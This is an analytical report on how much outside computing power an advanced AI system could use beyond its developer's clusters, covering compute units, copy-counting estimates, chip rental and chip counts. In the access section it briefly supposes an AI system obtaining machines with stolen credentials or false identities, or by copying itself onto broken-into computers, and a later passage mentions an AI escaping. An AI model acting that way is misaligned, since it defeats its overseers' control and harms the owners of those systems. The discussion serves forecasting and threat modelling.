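# How much computing power an advanced AI system could use beyond its developer's own clusters

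## What the question means and how compute is measured

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google develop AI models on large clusters of specialised chips and run the finished models on the same kinds of chips. "Compute" means the processing capacity of those chips, or the amount of calculation done with it. A finished model is a file that its developer can copy very cheaply, so the number of copies running on a given day depends on how many chips the developer can find to run them. Forecasts of how many copies could run usually count only the machines that trained the model. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, a May 2026 article from Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps public datasets on AI hardware, puts much of the world's AI compute outside the leading developers. A deployed system might reach some of this compute through rented datacentre capacity, partners' clouds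 or public supercomputers. The size of its training cluster doesn't show how much it could use, and the answer depends a good deal on what "use" means.

### From one training cluster to many copies

An AI datacentre holds its chips in cabinets called racks. One common Nvidia rack contains 72 GPUs (processors descended from graphics chips) and draws more than 100 kilowatts, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. A training cluster is a group of racks with connections fast enough for thousands of chips to work on a single calculation. OpenAI probably trained GPT-4, released in 2023, on about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips. Two years later, xAI trained Grok 4 on the equivalent of about 100,000 of the newer H100s.

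Training produces a model by passing enormous amounts of data through a network and repeatedly adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Inference is running the finished model, with the weights fixed, to compute an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. During training, chips across the whole cluster have to keep exchanging results because they are all adjusting the same weights. Inference instead splits into separate jobs, and each job needs only enough chips to hold one copy of the weights and the text being processed.

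A developer can load a finished model onto the cluster that trained it and onto suitable machines elsewhere. Distance matters little for most uses. According to Epoch AI's figures, a signal takes about 50 milliseconds to travel from Texas to Tokyo, while a model needs about ten seconds to write a thousand-word answer.

Forecasts usually divide the available compute by the compute that one copy of a model needs. A "copy" here means one of many parallel streams of work, since one set of weights in memory normally serves many requests at once. Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI systems, measures something close to this. Its AA-AgentPerf test replays recorded sessions of coding agents (models that work through long programming tasks) to find how many a hardware system can serve at once at the speed customers expect. In the first results, from June 2026, Nvidia's Blackwell chips served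 far more agents per megawatt than the preceding Hopper generation, which includes the H100. The number of copies a developer could run therefore depends on the kind of chips it can access as well as how many.

A developer may also control more machines than it uses for a training run. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) records that Meta built a cluster of 100,000 H100s in late 2024 but trained Llama 4 Behemoth, the largest run it disclosed in 2025, on 32,000. The other chips in a developer's fleet run experiments and serve customers. A forecast that starts from one training run can therefore miss a large part of the developer's own fleet.

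### FLOP, FLOP/s and the H100-equivalent

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, meaning a single multiplication or addition on non-integer numbers. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second, and Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) treats it as the standard measure of a chip's performance. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took around 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would take about 29 days to perform that many operations if each chip ran at its full advertised speed of 1.979 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, or about 58 days at half that speed.

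Datacentres hold many kinds of chip, and a plain count of them adds unlike things together. The five largest chip designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by late 2025, for instance, but this is a number of units, old and new, fast and slow. The H100-equivalent (H100e) puts them on one scale by stating each chip's peak speed as a multiple of one H100. For *N* chips, each with a peak of *P* operations per second in an 8-bit format:

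H100e = *N* × *P* / (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100e (Epoch AI, *AI Chip Users*, 2026). Amazon's Trainium2 is less powerful than an H100, and *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) counts about one and a half of them as one H100e.

A chip's speed depends on how many binary digits (bits) it uses to store each number, and as a rough rule halving the bits doubles the speed. The online reference *Hardware Assumptions and Units* gives the H100 about 989 trillion operations a second in 16-bit formats and about 1,979 trillion in 8-bit ones. Epoch bases its unit on the 8-bit figure because, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* explains, 8-bit formats are now common in inference and in training at the major developers. For chips without an 8-bit mode, it uses the 16-bit speed. The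 choice of format seldom changes how chips compare with one another, since most of them speed up by similar factors when the format shrinks. But it can distort comparisons between sources, because dividing a cluster's 16-bit speed by the H100's 8-bit speed makes the cluster look half its size. The unit also doesn't account for 4-bit arithmetic, which Blackwell chips support and Hopper chips do not.

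Some of the inputs are also uncertain. Huawei has published no 8-bit figure for its Ascend 910C, so You and colleagues assumed twice the 16-bit speed. For the older 910B, they had to work with 16-bit ratings that ranged from 280 to 400 trillion operations a second.

### Why peak speed overstates useful work

All these speeds are manufacturers' maximums, which assume ideal conditions. The essay series *Transformative AI and Compute* lists this first among the shortcomings of such measures. In inference, the main obstacle to reaching these speeds is memory. To produce a token, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory, and an H100 can read about 3.35 trillion bytes a second. In the time it takes to read one byte, it could perform about 590 operations at peak speed. But a weight in 8-bit format takes up one byte, and for a single conversation it is used in only two operations per token,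 one multiplication and one addition. The arithmetic units would then be busy about 0.3% of the time. Operators reduce this idle time by processing many conversations in one batch, so that the chip can use each weight it reads for all of them. On these numbers, it takes nearly 300 simultaneous conversations to keep the chip fully occupied, and each conversation has its own stored text, which also takes up memory and reading time.

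Two chips with the same H100e can therefore do different amounts of work. Nvidia's H200 has the same peak arithmetic speed as the H100 and counts as one H100e, although it has about 75% more memory and reads it over 40% faster. How the chips are arranged also matters. A forum essay, *The case for more fine-grained tracking of compute for AI*, describes an Nvidia design that runs the arithmetic-heavy phase of inference on one set of chips and the memory-heavy phase on another, which keeps more of the hardware busy without changing its peak speed. Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* accordingly includes a test that runs the same model on different platforms and measures tokens per second per chip.

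In November 2026 Epoch published an Inference Performance Index that measures memory and the links between chips as well as raw speed. By that measure, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. So H100e overstates the useful work chips do at any one time, and probably understates how fast the capacity to run copies is growing. Nearly all the available counts still use H100e, and it is good enough for questions where the answer might be a factor of two or a factor of twenty.

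### "Own" clusters and three kinds of access

Counting only the machines a developer owns would be useless for OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest developers, because cloud partners own virtually all the capacity the two use. Epoch AI names Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave as OpenAI's main suppliers, and Amazon and Google as Anthropic's, with SpaceX and CoreWeave joining them in 2026. xAI also rented a training cluster, using 20,000 H100s from Oracle to train Grok 2. Conversely, a company's AI laboratory may not be able to use all the chips the company owns. Google probably owns more AI chips than any other company, but Google DeepMind cannot use a large part of them, because Google rents them to other firms or needs them for other products.

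A developer's "own clusters" are the computing capacity it already controls, whether through ownership, allocation from a parent company or a long lease. All other capacity is "outside capacity". New contracts can change which category a datacentre falls into. Colossus 1, a SpaceX datacentre near Memphis, was outside capacity for Anthropic until May 2026, when Anthropic agreed to rent all of it.

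An AI system can reach outside capacity in three ways, and estimates that mix them are hard to interpret.

In the simplest case, the developer rents more machines and decides how to use them, whether for research, for serving customers or for running thousands of copies of the AI system on one of the developer's own projects. Money and the supply of machines limit how much it can rent. This case includes an AI system that orders machines through its developer's account, even if no employee approves each order, because the developer gets the bill and can cancel.

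A partner cloud may instead run the model for its own customers, as Amazon, Google and Microsoft all do with other companies' models. More copies run as a result, but they do the customers' work, and Epoch AI notes that the developer may be unable to move the machines to research. On Epoch's high estimate, Microsoft's use of its own chips to run OpenAI's models may come to as much as a quarter of OpenAI's fleet. Partner clouds accounted for roughly a tenth of Anthropic's compute in 2025. Epoch includes these machines in Anthropic's total because Anthropic pays for them and books all the revenue, but it leaves Microsoft's machines out of OpenAI's total because OpenAI did not pay for them. A count of all running copies of a model should include this compute, but an estimate of how much work the developer could direct should mostly exclude it.

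Finally, the system could obtain machines without an accountable customer, meaning a person or firm that the provider can identify, bill and cut off. It might use stolen cloud credentials, open accounts under a false identity, or copy itself onto computers it has broken into. The amount of compute it could get this way depends less on the size of the rental market than on how well providers check their customers and how long unauthorised use goes unnoticed.

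### How companies rent chips

When the trade press says that a company "buys" compute from a cloud provider, the company is usually renting chips. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026), a study by three Bank of Italy economists, describes two main arrangements. Under pay-as-you-go, or on-demand, rental, the customer pays for each hour (sometimes each minute or second) of GPU time, with separate charges for storage and network traffic. The largest providers publish these prices. Large customers instead negotiate contracts in which they commit to a minimum spend and may get dedicated capacity in return. Outsiders often cannot see the terms of these contracts.

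AI developers normally rent computing power through long, negotiated contracts. These typically last five years, according to the industry research firm SemiAnalysis, cited by Epoch AI. The contracts are formal partly because they involve so much money. Renting 20,000 H100s at $2 an hour each costs about $350 million a year, and clusters of that size are now small.

Providers also rent out idle machines at a discount as "spot" capacity, which they can take back at short notice for a better-paying customer. This suits work that can stop and resume. A copy of a model that loses its machine can continue its task on another if it has saved its progress, but losing some chips badly disrupts a training run across thousands of them. On-demand and spot rental are the quick ways to get more compute, but they are limited to what long-term contracts leave over.

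### Installed, rentable and vacant chips

Most public counts of AI chips start with sales. A chip that Nvidia has sold may still be in a warehouse, in transit or waiting for power, and Epoch AI assumes a lag of between half a quarter and two quarters before a sold chip is in use. The operational stock (chips installed and working) is therefore smaller than the number sold, and the gap is wide when sales are growing fast. Retired chips also add to the gap, but Epoch AI thinks the effect is small and does not subtract them.

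Rentable capacity is the part of the operational stock that its owners let to outside customers, whether or not anyone has already booked it. Vacant capacity is the part of rentable capacity that nobody has booked. At the end of 2025, Google owned chips worth about 5 million H100e, on Epoch AI's central estimate, of which about 3.4 million were running. About half of Google's AI compute serves its cloud business, or about 1.7 million H100e of the running chips. Epoch guesses that about 35% of that half runs Google DeepMind's own models, including Gemini for business customers. This leaves roughly 1.1 million H100e for outside renters and for running other companies' models, less than a quarter of what Google owned. Anthropic and others had already booked part of that.

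The amount of unused computing power is much harder to establish. Carpinelli and colleagues judged in January 2026 that existing AI infrastructure was "broadly at full capacity", based on reports of high utilisation and unmet demand. That is good reason to expect few unbooked chips, but it is not a count of them. A customer can also reserve a cluster and leave some of it idle. Epoch's estimates of how much compute each developer uses measure the capacity available to the developer and do not model how heavily it uses the chips.

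Vacant capacity limits how much compute a developer could add within days at roughly current prices. Over a longer period, the developer can outbid other customers as their contracts end, or sign for chips that are not yet installed. The new chips would probably provide much more compute than the expiring contracts. The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI, so the five-year contracts now expiring cover only a small fraction of it.

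Headroom measures the gain from any of these routes. It is the factor by which a developer's compute would grow if it obtained a given share of the outside capacity. A developer with 1 million H100e that obtained another 500,000 would have a headroom of 1.5. A headroom figure needs a date as well as a stated share, because the developer's compute and the outside capacity both change over time. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, faster than the world's stock grew in 2025. If a developer keeps outgrowing the world's stock, the outside capacity shrinks each year relative to its own.

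## Arguments from theory: the training cluster or the world's chips

Forecasts that count only the training cluster assume, in effect, that the developer's headroom is one. Stewart Hunter and Taylor (2024), in *Counting AGIs*, work through that assumption step by step and defend it. By AGI (artificial general intelligence), they mean an AI system that can do virtually anything a human professional can do, without supervision. They wrote the piece in four weeks for a course on AI governance, and it has a few arithmetic slips. It is still a good place to start, because it gathers the earlier estimates and because Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied with a clear statement of the opposite view.

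### The copy-counting formula

The formula is a single division, with both quantities in FLOP/s:

copies = available compute ÷ compute per copy

Developers seldom publish the first quantity, so forecasters infer it from the training run. If a run took *F* operations over *T* seconds, the chips must have delivered *F* ÷ *T* operations a second on average, and after training the same chips can deliver about as much again for running the model. This is training-run imputation. Stewart Hunter and Taylor apply it to a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, roughly the largest that Epoch AI's projections allowed by 2030, and assume that the run lasts 100 days:

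2 × 10²⁹ ÷ (100 × 86,400) = 2.31 × 10²² FLOP/s

One figure they use for the computing power each copy needs comes from Joseph Carlsmith, who estimated in 2020 that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to match the human brain, given the right software. Dividing the available computing power by that figure gives about 23 million copies.

Tom Davidson, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, had already made this calculation for GPT-4 in *Continuous doesn't mean slow*, a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence. He put the training compute at 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the training time at four months, which gives about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. The compute per copy depends on the number of weights, which OpenAI has not published. Davidson inferred it from "Chinchilla scaling", the finding that a developer gets the best model from a fixed compute budget by training on about 20 tokens per weight.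 Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token, so a model with *N* weights needs 6 × *N* × 20*N*, or 120*N*², operations. Setting this equal to 3 × 10²⁵ gives 500 billion weights. Running a model takes about two operations per weight per token, so each token takes 10¹² FLOP and the cluster could produce 3 million tokens a second. Davidson counted ten tokens a second as the output of one person thinking, so the cluster could run 300,000 copies. The cluster's memory could not hold 300,000 sets of weights, as he noted, but copies can share a set.

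*Counting AGIs* reprints this calculation with Epoch AI's later, lower estimate of training compute, 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP over 115 days, but still gives the result as 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Those inputs give 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, or about 200,000 copies if the compute per token stays the same. Davidson's original inputs give his result whether training took 115 days or four months.

The number of weights turns out to cancel. For a model trained on *D* tokens over *T* seconds, with each copy producing *r* tokens a second:

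copies = (6 × *N* × *D* ÷ *T*) ÷ (2 × *N* × *r*) = 3*D* ÷ (*T* × *r*)

A larger model takes more computing power to run, but training it on the same data in the same time also takes a proportionally larger cluster. The estimated number of copies the cluster could run therefore grows only when the developer trains on more data or finishes sooner. Davidson assumed that GPT-5 would have ten times GPT-4's weights and ten times its data, and that GPT-6 would have ten times as much of each again. Because of the added data, his estimate rises from hundreds of thousands of copies to millions and then to tens of millions, even though each copy needs more computing power.

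The same cancellation explains the lowest numbers in *Counting AGIs*. One of its five methods fixes the ratio between training compute and compute per token at GPT-3's value, about 900 billion to one. Since that ratio is 3*D*, the method in effect assumes that an AGI would learn from no more text than GPT-3 did, about 300 billion tokens. If each copy runs at ten tokens a second, the method gives about 10,000 copies regardless of the size of the training run. Stewart Hunter and Taylor call it the least appealing of their methods, and there is little reason to give it any weight.

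### Three other estimates, and what counts as a copy

Holden Karnofsky made a related claim in *AI could defeat all of us combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes, though he estimated a total amount of compute rather than a speed, as Davidson did. He wrote that if the creator of the first human-level AI used as much compute to run it as to train it, this would be enough to run several hundred million copies for about a year each, over a thousand times the workforce of Intel or Google. That requires either a very large training run or copies that take little compute to run. Running 300 million copies for a year takes about 10³¹ FLOP at Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, nearly fifty times the 2030 run above. It takes about 10³⁰ FLOP at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, the figure Byrnes prefers for the brain.

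In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, expected many millions of AI copies, equivalent to perhaps 100 million humans. He based this on the GPUs he expected developers to have for inference by the time AGI arrived, rather than on the training cluster. His number is high partly because he assumed that the best model's cost per token would stay flat, with better algorithms offsetting the higher cost of running larger models. He supported this assumption by noting that GPT-4 cost less to use in 2024 than GPT-3 had at its release. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that the resources used to train a model could run millions of instances of it at 10 to 100 times human speed, given the clusters projected for about 2027.

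Davidson, Karnofsky and Amodei all start from the compute that trained the model, so the agreement among these estimates is weaker evidence than it looks. The forecasters also convert tokens into people at different rates. Aschenbrenner equated a person's inner monologue with 100 tokens a minute, while Davidson used 600. At Aschenbrenner's rate, the GPT-4 cluster in Davidson's estimate would match the thinking of 1.8 million people.

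A larger uncertainty is how many tokens the system needs to finish a piece of work. Stewart Hunter and Taylor allow for this with a factor they call capabilities per token. If it is 0.001, the system needs a thousand times as many tokens as a person would for the same task, because it makes mistakes, backtracks, or pursues the wrong things first. The number of human-equivalents should then fall a thousandfold, from 300,000 to 300 in Davidson's case. (The formula as printed divides by this factor, which would make the number rise. The available compute has to be multiplied by it.)

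One reader of *Counting AGIs* thought that the first transformative system would probably need every available technique at once, including enormous amounts of inference compute. The training cluster might then run only a handful of copies, perhaps just one, and a developer that wanted more would need outside capacity from the first day. Another reader expected such a system to find ways to remove most of its own inefficiency within hours or days. Neither had evidence of how quickly this would happen, and the number of copies on the first day depends heavily on it.

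### How much of a developer's fleet a training run reveals

A developer must have at least the compute that its training run used, so imputation sets a lower limit on the size of its own clusters. Stewart Hunter and Taylor give the example of a company that trains on 10% of its compute and serves customers with the rest. If it used all of its compute to run the new system, it would have ten times the imputed amount. They settle on a much smaller correction, because Epoch AI had found that an even split between training and inference was close to optimal and that OpenAI's actual split looked similar. With an even split, a developer that stopped training would only double its compute for running copies.

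GPT-5 shows how imputation can go wrong. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* attributes the drop to new post-training techniques (methods applied after a model's main training), which let OpenAI match an expensive model with a much cheaper run. In the article's illustration, about $20 million of initial training plus $2 million of post-training matches a run that cost about $200 million. Total development costs may not have fallen, because experiments took more compute. An outsider who relied on imputation would have concluded that OpenAI's clusters had shrunk while its computing power was growing about fourfold a year.

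The projections for 2026 are also low. *Counting AGIs* projected a largest run of 9.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP that year, or 1.12 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s over 100 days. That is about 57,000 H100e at full advertised speed, or 170,000 at a third of that speed. On Epoch AI's central estimate, Google had about 1.7 million H100e running outside its cloud business at the end of 2025. Search and other products need many of those chips, but the total is about ten times the 170,000 figure.

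Imputation also errs in the other direction, because it treats every operation per second achieved in training as available for inference, although inference often leaves chips idle while they fetch data from memory. Stewart Hunter and Taylor's chip-based method illustrates this. It starts from Epoch AI's projection that a leading company might have access to 102 million H100e in 2030. The writer Benjamin Todd estimates that an H100 running GPT-4 produces about 256 tokens a second, and the method assumes that a 2030 model would have 100 times as many weights and run 100 times more slowly. Together, those chips would then produce 261 million tokens a second, enough for 26 million copies at Davidson's rate of ten tokens a second each.

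Imputing from the 2030 training run, with the same hundredfold increase in Davidson's compute per token, gives about 22 million copies. The two results are close because two errors nearly cancel. The imputed 2.2 × 10²² FLOP/s is only about 11% of the peak speed of 102 million H100e, but imputation treats all of it as useful work, while the chip-based method assumes that each chip does useful work at about 13% of its peak. Todd thought that future chips with better memory might reach about 50%, against 15% for the H100, which would raise the chip-based count to 87 million. So imputation may give a tolerable estimate of the number of copies on a developer's own machines, but it is a poor guide to how many machines the developer has.

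Usage data offer a rough check. Stewart Hunter and Taylor doubled a 2023 estimate of 13 million daily ChatGPT users and assumed that each user sent 15 queries a day and got 2,000 tokens per reply. This comes to about 9 million tokens a second, three times what Davidson calculated GPT-4's entire training cluster could produce. Every input is a guess, and OpenAI was by then serving cheaper models than the original GPT-4, so the threefold difference is only weak evidence that its fleet had outgrown the training cluster.

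### Hardware overhang

The idea that a new AI system might need far less computing power than already exists is older than large language models. In 2010 Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg considered a future in which software is the last part of human-level AI to be developed. Hardware would keep getting cheaper while programmers searched for the right design, so the first working program could immediately run in many copies or at high speed. Nick Bostrom called this possibility a "hardware overhang" in *Superintelligence* (2014). The research group AI Impacts defines an overhang as a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists when someone develops the software.

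This older argument concerns all the world's computers, and the size of the overhang depends on how late the software arrives. The argument from training clusters doesn't depend on a delay, because training a large model takes so much more compute than running one copy that whoever finishes training necessarily has a surplus. The essay *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, by a writer using the name devrandom, illustrates this with Llama 3 70B, a model with 70 billion weights that Meta trained on a cluster of about 24,000 GPUs. One H100 GPU can produce about 2,000 tokens a second with the finished model, so at 40 tokens a second per copy the cluster could run 1.2 million copies. The essay assumes that similar ratios would hold for an AGI.

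Some readers of the essay questioned how much a million copies would achieve, since identical copies share the same blind spots and splitting up a task helps little when each step depends on the one before. Others thought the copies would cooperate better than people do, because the developer could train one on something new and send the updated weights to the rest. If copies beyond the first million add little, the developer has little reason to rent outside machines for them.

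So there are two overhangs. The overhang inside the training cluster follows from arithmetic for any system that resembles current models. The overhang from everyone else's chips matters to a developer only if the developer can get access to them.

### Would competitors and governments keep the rest out of reach?

Under the heading "Multinational Compute", Stewart Hunter and Taylor accept that the world has many other supercomputers and datacentres, and that their owners might lease more of them to AI developers if running AI became lucrative. Older chips would do, since inference is less demanding than training. An American developer might look beyond the United States to Canada, Britain, Japan and the European Union.

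They nevertheless keep the training run as their measure, for two reasons. A company that built AGI would compete fiercely with other firms for chips, so it could not easily obtain machines it had not built itself. A government that built AGI would probably impose strict security and exclude any computer outside the project. They allow for several developers by multiplying the result by two or three, which raises the number of copies in the world but still limits each developer to its own cluster.

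Byrnes thought that the first reason supported the opposite conclusion. If only Company A has AI that can replace a skilled person in any remote job, it can earn more from an hour of rented chip time than any other customer can. It can therefore outbid them all, use the profits to rent more, and continue until it is renting all the chips in the world's clouds. If Company B has equally good AI, the two companies outbid everyone else, and the chips run AGI whichever of them wins. He granted that a government or a cautious company might refuse to put the system on other people's servers, but he expected this to last only a few months, because a rival might reproduce the system, a thief might take the weights, or the AI might escape and copy itself.

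The two-company case matters more for headroom than it did for Byrnes's argument. He was asking how many AGIs there would be in total, which doesn't depend on who rents the chips. But a developer that wants copies for its own projects cares a great deal whether a rival gets the chips. Competition also raises rents, so more of the profit goes to Company C. The crowding-out argument is also too strong, however, because competitors do lease machines to one another, as Anthropic's rental of SpaceX's Colossus 1 shows.

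The most useful reply came from a commenter, ryan_b, who pointed out that compute produces revenue only when customers decide to buy. Companies take time to test a new service, sign for it and reorganise their work around it. Meanwhile, the cloud provider cannot give its existing customers' chips to a higher bidder until their contracts end. ryan_b expected the AGI developer to get only a small fraction of the total in the first round of renting, but added that this might still enormously increase the number of copies. For example, a developer that starts with 5% of the world's compute could run twice as many copies if it rented another 5%.

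Part of the exchange was about how long the developer would be limited to its own machines. *Counting AGIs* describes five reasons why AI might stay at about human level for some time: a technical plateau, a government pause, a collapse in chip supply, voluntary restraint by developers, and the long preparation for the next training run. Byrnes answered that most of these would delay the next system without stopping anyone from running the existing one on existing chips. A war over Taiwan, for instance, would cut off new chips but leave the old ones working. Taylor conceded much of this but maintained that a pause might cover all the leading companies, and that a barely general AI would be less likely to escape than a superhuman one. He also agreed that the developer could rent more compute over time, but he expected long contracts to tie up part of the supply and did not think it was obvious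 how quickly the developer could get more.

Byrnes seems to be right that competition gives a developer with more valuable uses for chips a larger share of them. The contracts slow this shift, but they can't delay it for very long while the world's stock of chips is tripling in a year, because two-thirds of the chips at the end of such a year are new. However, other companies may have reserved many of those new chips in advance.

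### Does a developer that rents have money left?

Readers of Karnofsky's post raised a more basic objection, that the developer may lack the money to run the copies. A supercomputer it owns is available for other work once training ends, but if it rented servers by the hour, it has to pay for every hour the copies run, and training may have used up its whole budget.

Karnofsky replied that the argument requires about twice the resources needed for training. He argued that investors who had paid for a speculative training run would probably provide at least as much again once it produced a transformative system. If the first developer could not raise the money, in his view, compute would soon be cheap enough for somebody to afford both the training and the copies.

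The first part of this answer is persuasive for a system that visibly works, although the sums are large. Running a cluster for a year costs more than six times as much as using it for a 58-day training run, whatever the hourly price. The usual five-year contract also weakens the objection somewhat, because a developer that finishes training early in the term still has the cluster and owes rent whether or not it uses the machines. The objection still applies to outside capacity, because each additional machine adds a new expense.

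### The outbidding argument in numbers

Byrnes's argument rests on the claim that no ordinary customer could come close to the AGI developer's bid for chips. Whether that is true depends on how many chips each copy of the AGI needs. If a copy needs eight H100s and each rents for $4.50 an hour, the copy costs $36 an hour to run, and the developer profits only if an hour of its work sells for more than that. If a copy needs *k* chips and an hour of its work sells for *v* dollars, the developer can bid up to *v* ÷ *k* dollars per chip-hour without losing money. For a copy that earns $100 an hour on eight chips, that limit is $12.50.

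The table applies this to a range of cases, counting only rent as a cost. The chips per copy in the first three rows follow from the token speeds used by devrandom and by Stewart Hunter and Taylor. The last column assumes that an hour of work is worth $100, although Llama 3 and GPT-4 could not earn that much an hour unaided.

| Case | H100s per copy | Rent per copy-hour at $4.50 a chip | Highest affordable rent per chip-hour |
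|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B at 40 tokens a second | 0.02 | $0.09 | $5,000 |
| GPT-4 at 10 tokens a second | 0.04 | $0.18 | $2,560 |
| Model 100 times GPT-4's size at 10 tokens a second | 3.9 | $17.58 | $25.60 |
| Copy that needs eight chips | 8 | $36 | $12.50 |
| Copy that needs a 72-chip rack | 72 | $324 | $1.39 |

If human-level work needed no more compute than today's chatbots, the developer could pay hundreds of times the going rate for chips, and Byrnes's conclusion would follow easily. At eight chips per copy, the margin is much narrower, and some existing customers might match the developer's bid. For example, an H100 running GPT-4 at 256 tokens a second produces about 920,000 tokens an hour, which would bring in about $9 if a million tokens sold for $10. At 72 chips per copy, the developer could not profitably rent chips at the current price, even if each copy did the work of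 a $100-an-hour professional.

If the developer finds paying work for only half of the hours it rents, the break-even price of the eight-chip copy rises to $72 per working hour. Limited capital is a weaker constraint than limited demand, as long as margins are wide. If the developer pays each month's rent in advance and spends all of its revenue at the end of the month on renting more chips, it could multiply its rented fleet by 2.8 every month at $100 an hour, but at $40 an hour the fleet would grow by only 11% a month. Growth would be slower if providers insisted on commitments of several years, because somebody would have to guarantee the rent in case demand disappeared.

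All of these prices would change as the developer added copies. Rents would rise as it took chips from customers who valued them more and more, and the price of the work would fall as more copies competed for it. Suppose the work sells for $100 an hour at first, and each doubling of the number of copies raises rents by 15% and lowers the price of the work by 20%. (These rates are invented for illustration.) With eight chips per copy, after two doublings an hour of work sells for $64 and costs about $48 in rent. After three, it sells for about $51 and costs $55, so the expansion stops at about seven times the original number of copies. If the price of the work fell by only 10% per doubling, the expansion would stop at about 18 times. With one chip per copy and the original rates, it would remain profitable up to about 370 times, but the developer would probably run out of chips to rent long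 before then.

A developer might also rent chips at a loss, for instance to speed up its own research, in which case the limit is how much its investors will pay. For commercial work, the outbidding argument is convincing if a human-level copy runs on one or two chips, but doubtful if it needs dozens.

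## Counts of chips in company datacentres and public supercomputers

The number of chips other people own limits how far a developer could expand by renting. Nobody publishes an official world total. The most complete public estimates come from Epoch AI, which keeps separate datasets on the AI chips that designers have sold, the companies that own them and the compute that five leading developers use. Epoch estimates that designers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025 and that the five developers were using about 6 million. Public supercomputers add very little, since ten of the larger ones total about 160,000 H100e, or 1% of the chips then running.

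### From sales revenue to a number of chips

Nvidia designs most of the world's AI compute but only occasionally gives out unit sales. Epoch AI therefore starts from the revenue that Nvidia reports each quarter for datacentre computing, splits it among chip models with the help of remarks from earnings calls, and divides by an average price:

chips of one model = computing revenue × that model's share of revenue ÷ average price

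The estimated number of chips depends heavily on the assumed price. This method gives about $126 billion of revenue from Hopper chips sold outside China up to October 2025, which is 4.2 million chips at $30,000 each or 5 million at $25,000. These estimates can be checked against figures from Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, who said in late 2025 that the company had sold 4 million Hoppers for $100 billion and shipped 3 million of the newer Blackwells. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells. A Blackwell counts as about 2.5 H100e, so if Huang's round numbers were exact, the model would be too low by roughly 0.85 million H100e, or about 5% of the world total at the time. That is a small error for an estimate based on company accounts and press reports.

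The other designers disclose less. Google buys its TPUs through the chip company Broadcom, which handles their physical design and supply. Epoch AI estimates the number of TPUs by dividing Google's payments to Broadcom by a price per chip, which it calculates from the cost of the parts and Broadcom's profit margin. For Amazon's Trainium2, it relies mainly on a figure from Amazon, and for Huawei's chips on outside analysts.

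Two revisions in early 2026 show how much these estimates can change. In January, Epoch AI concluded that Google had switched to newer TPUs faster than Epoch had assumed. The estimated number of TPUs rose by only 5%, but their estimated total compute rose by 36%. In March, the new figure from Amazon reduced the estimate of Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million. At two-thirds of an H100e each, the chips removed from the estimate come to about 0.7 million H100e, more than all the compute xAI (now SpaceXAI, part of SpaceX) was using at the end of 2025.

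The published ranges come from Monte Carlo simulations. Each simulation draws a value for every uncertain input, such as a price or a delivery delay, from a range the modellers find plausible, calculates the resulting compute, and repeats this thousands of times. The published range covers the central 90% of results. According to Epoch AI, most of the ranges for chip sales extend by a factor of about 1.5 on either side of the median. These ranges are only as reliable as the modellers' judgement of the inputs, and the Trainium2 revision was larger than a range of that width would have allowed.

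### Chips sold and chips running

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gave the first published total in January 2026, more than 15 million H100e, when the Nvidia figures ran only to October 2025. In May, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put sales up to the end of 2025 at roughly 20 million H100e.

Fewer chips than that were running at the end of 2025. If chips start work one quarter after they are sold, those running were the ones sold by the end of September, about 16 million H100e. If they take two quarters, the figure is about 12 million. Sales were growing so fast that a one-quarter delay lowers the total by a fifth.

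There is little direct evidence on the delay. CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, said in May 2025 that delivered hardware took about three months to start earning money, and by the end of the year it was giving the time in weeks. But Nvidia often books a sale when it delivers chips to a server manufacturer, before the cloud company has received anything. Technical faults can also delay a whole generation of chips. Epoch AI notes that overheating in Blackwell racks delayed many installations by months in early 2025.

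Using a single average delay can also bias the count, because delays vary a good deal between chips. Suppose that the total sold triples annually, and that one-third of chips start running immediately while the rest wait a year. If 20 million H100e had been sold, about 11 million would be running (a third of the 20 million, plus two-thirds of the 6.7 million sold by a year earlier). Assuming that every chip waits a year would give only 6.7 million. This example is extreme, but milder variation biases the count in the same direction. The 12 million figure may therefore be too low even if many chips take two quarters to install.

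Figures for 2026 are less complete. *Largest AI Data Center*, a repost of an Epoch analysis, gives a world capacity of 20.2 million H100e on 31 March 2026. This is close to the amount sold by the end of 2025, as expected if chips start running about a quarter after they are sold. The autumn total has to be extrapolated. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the compute sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. The last quarter of 2025 added about 4 million H100e, so at that rate designers would have sold about 39 million by the end of September 2026, and about 31 million would have been running. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100e, about a quarter of the extrapolated total sales for that quarter.

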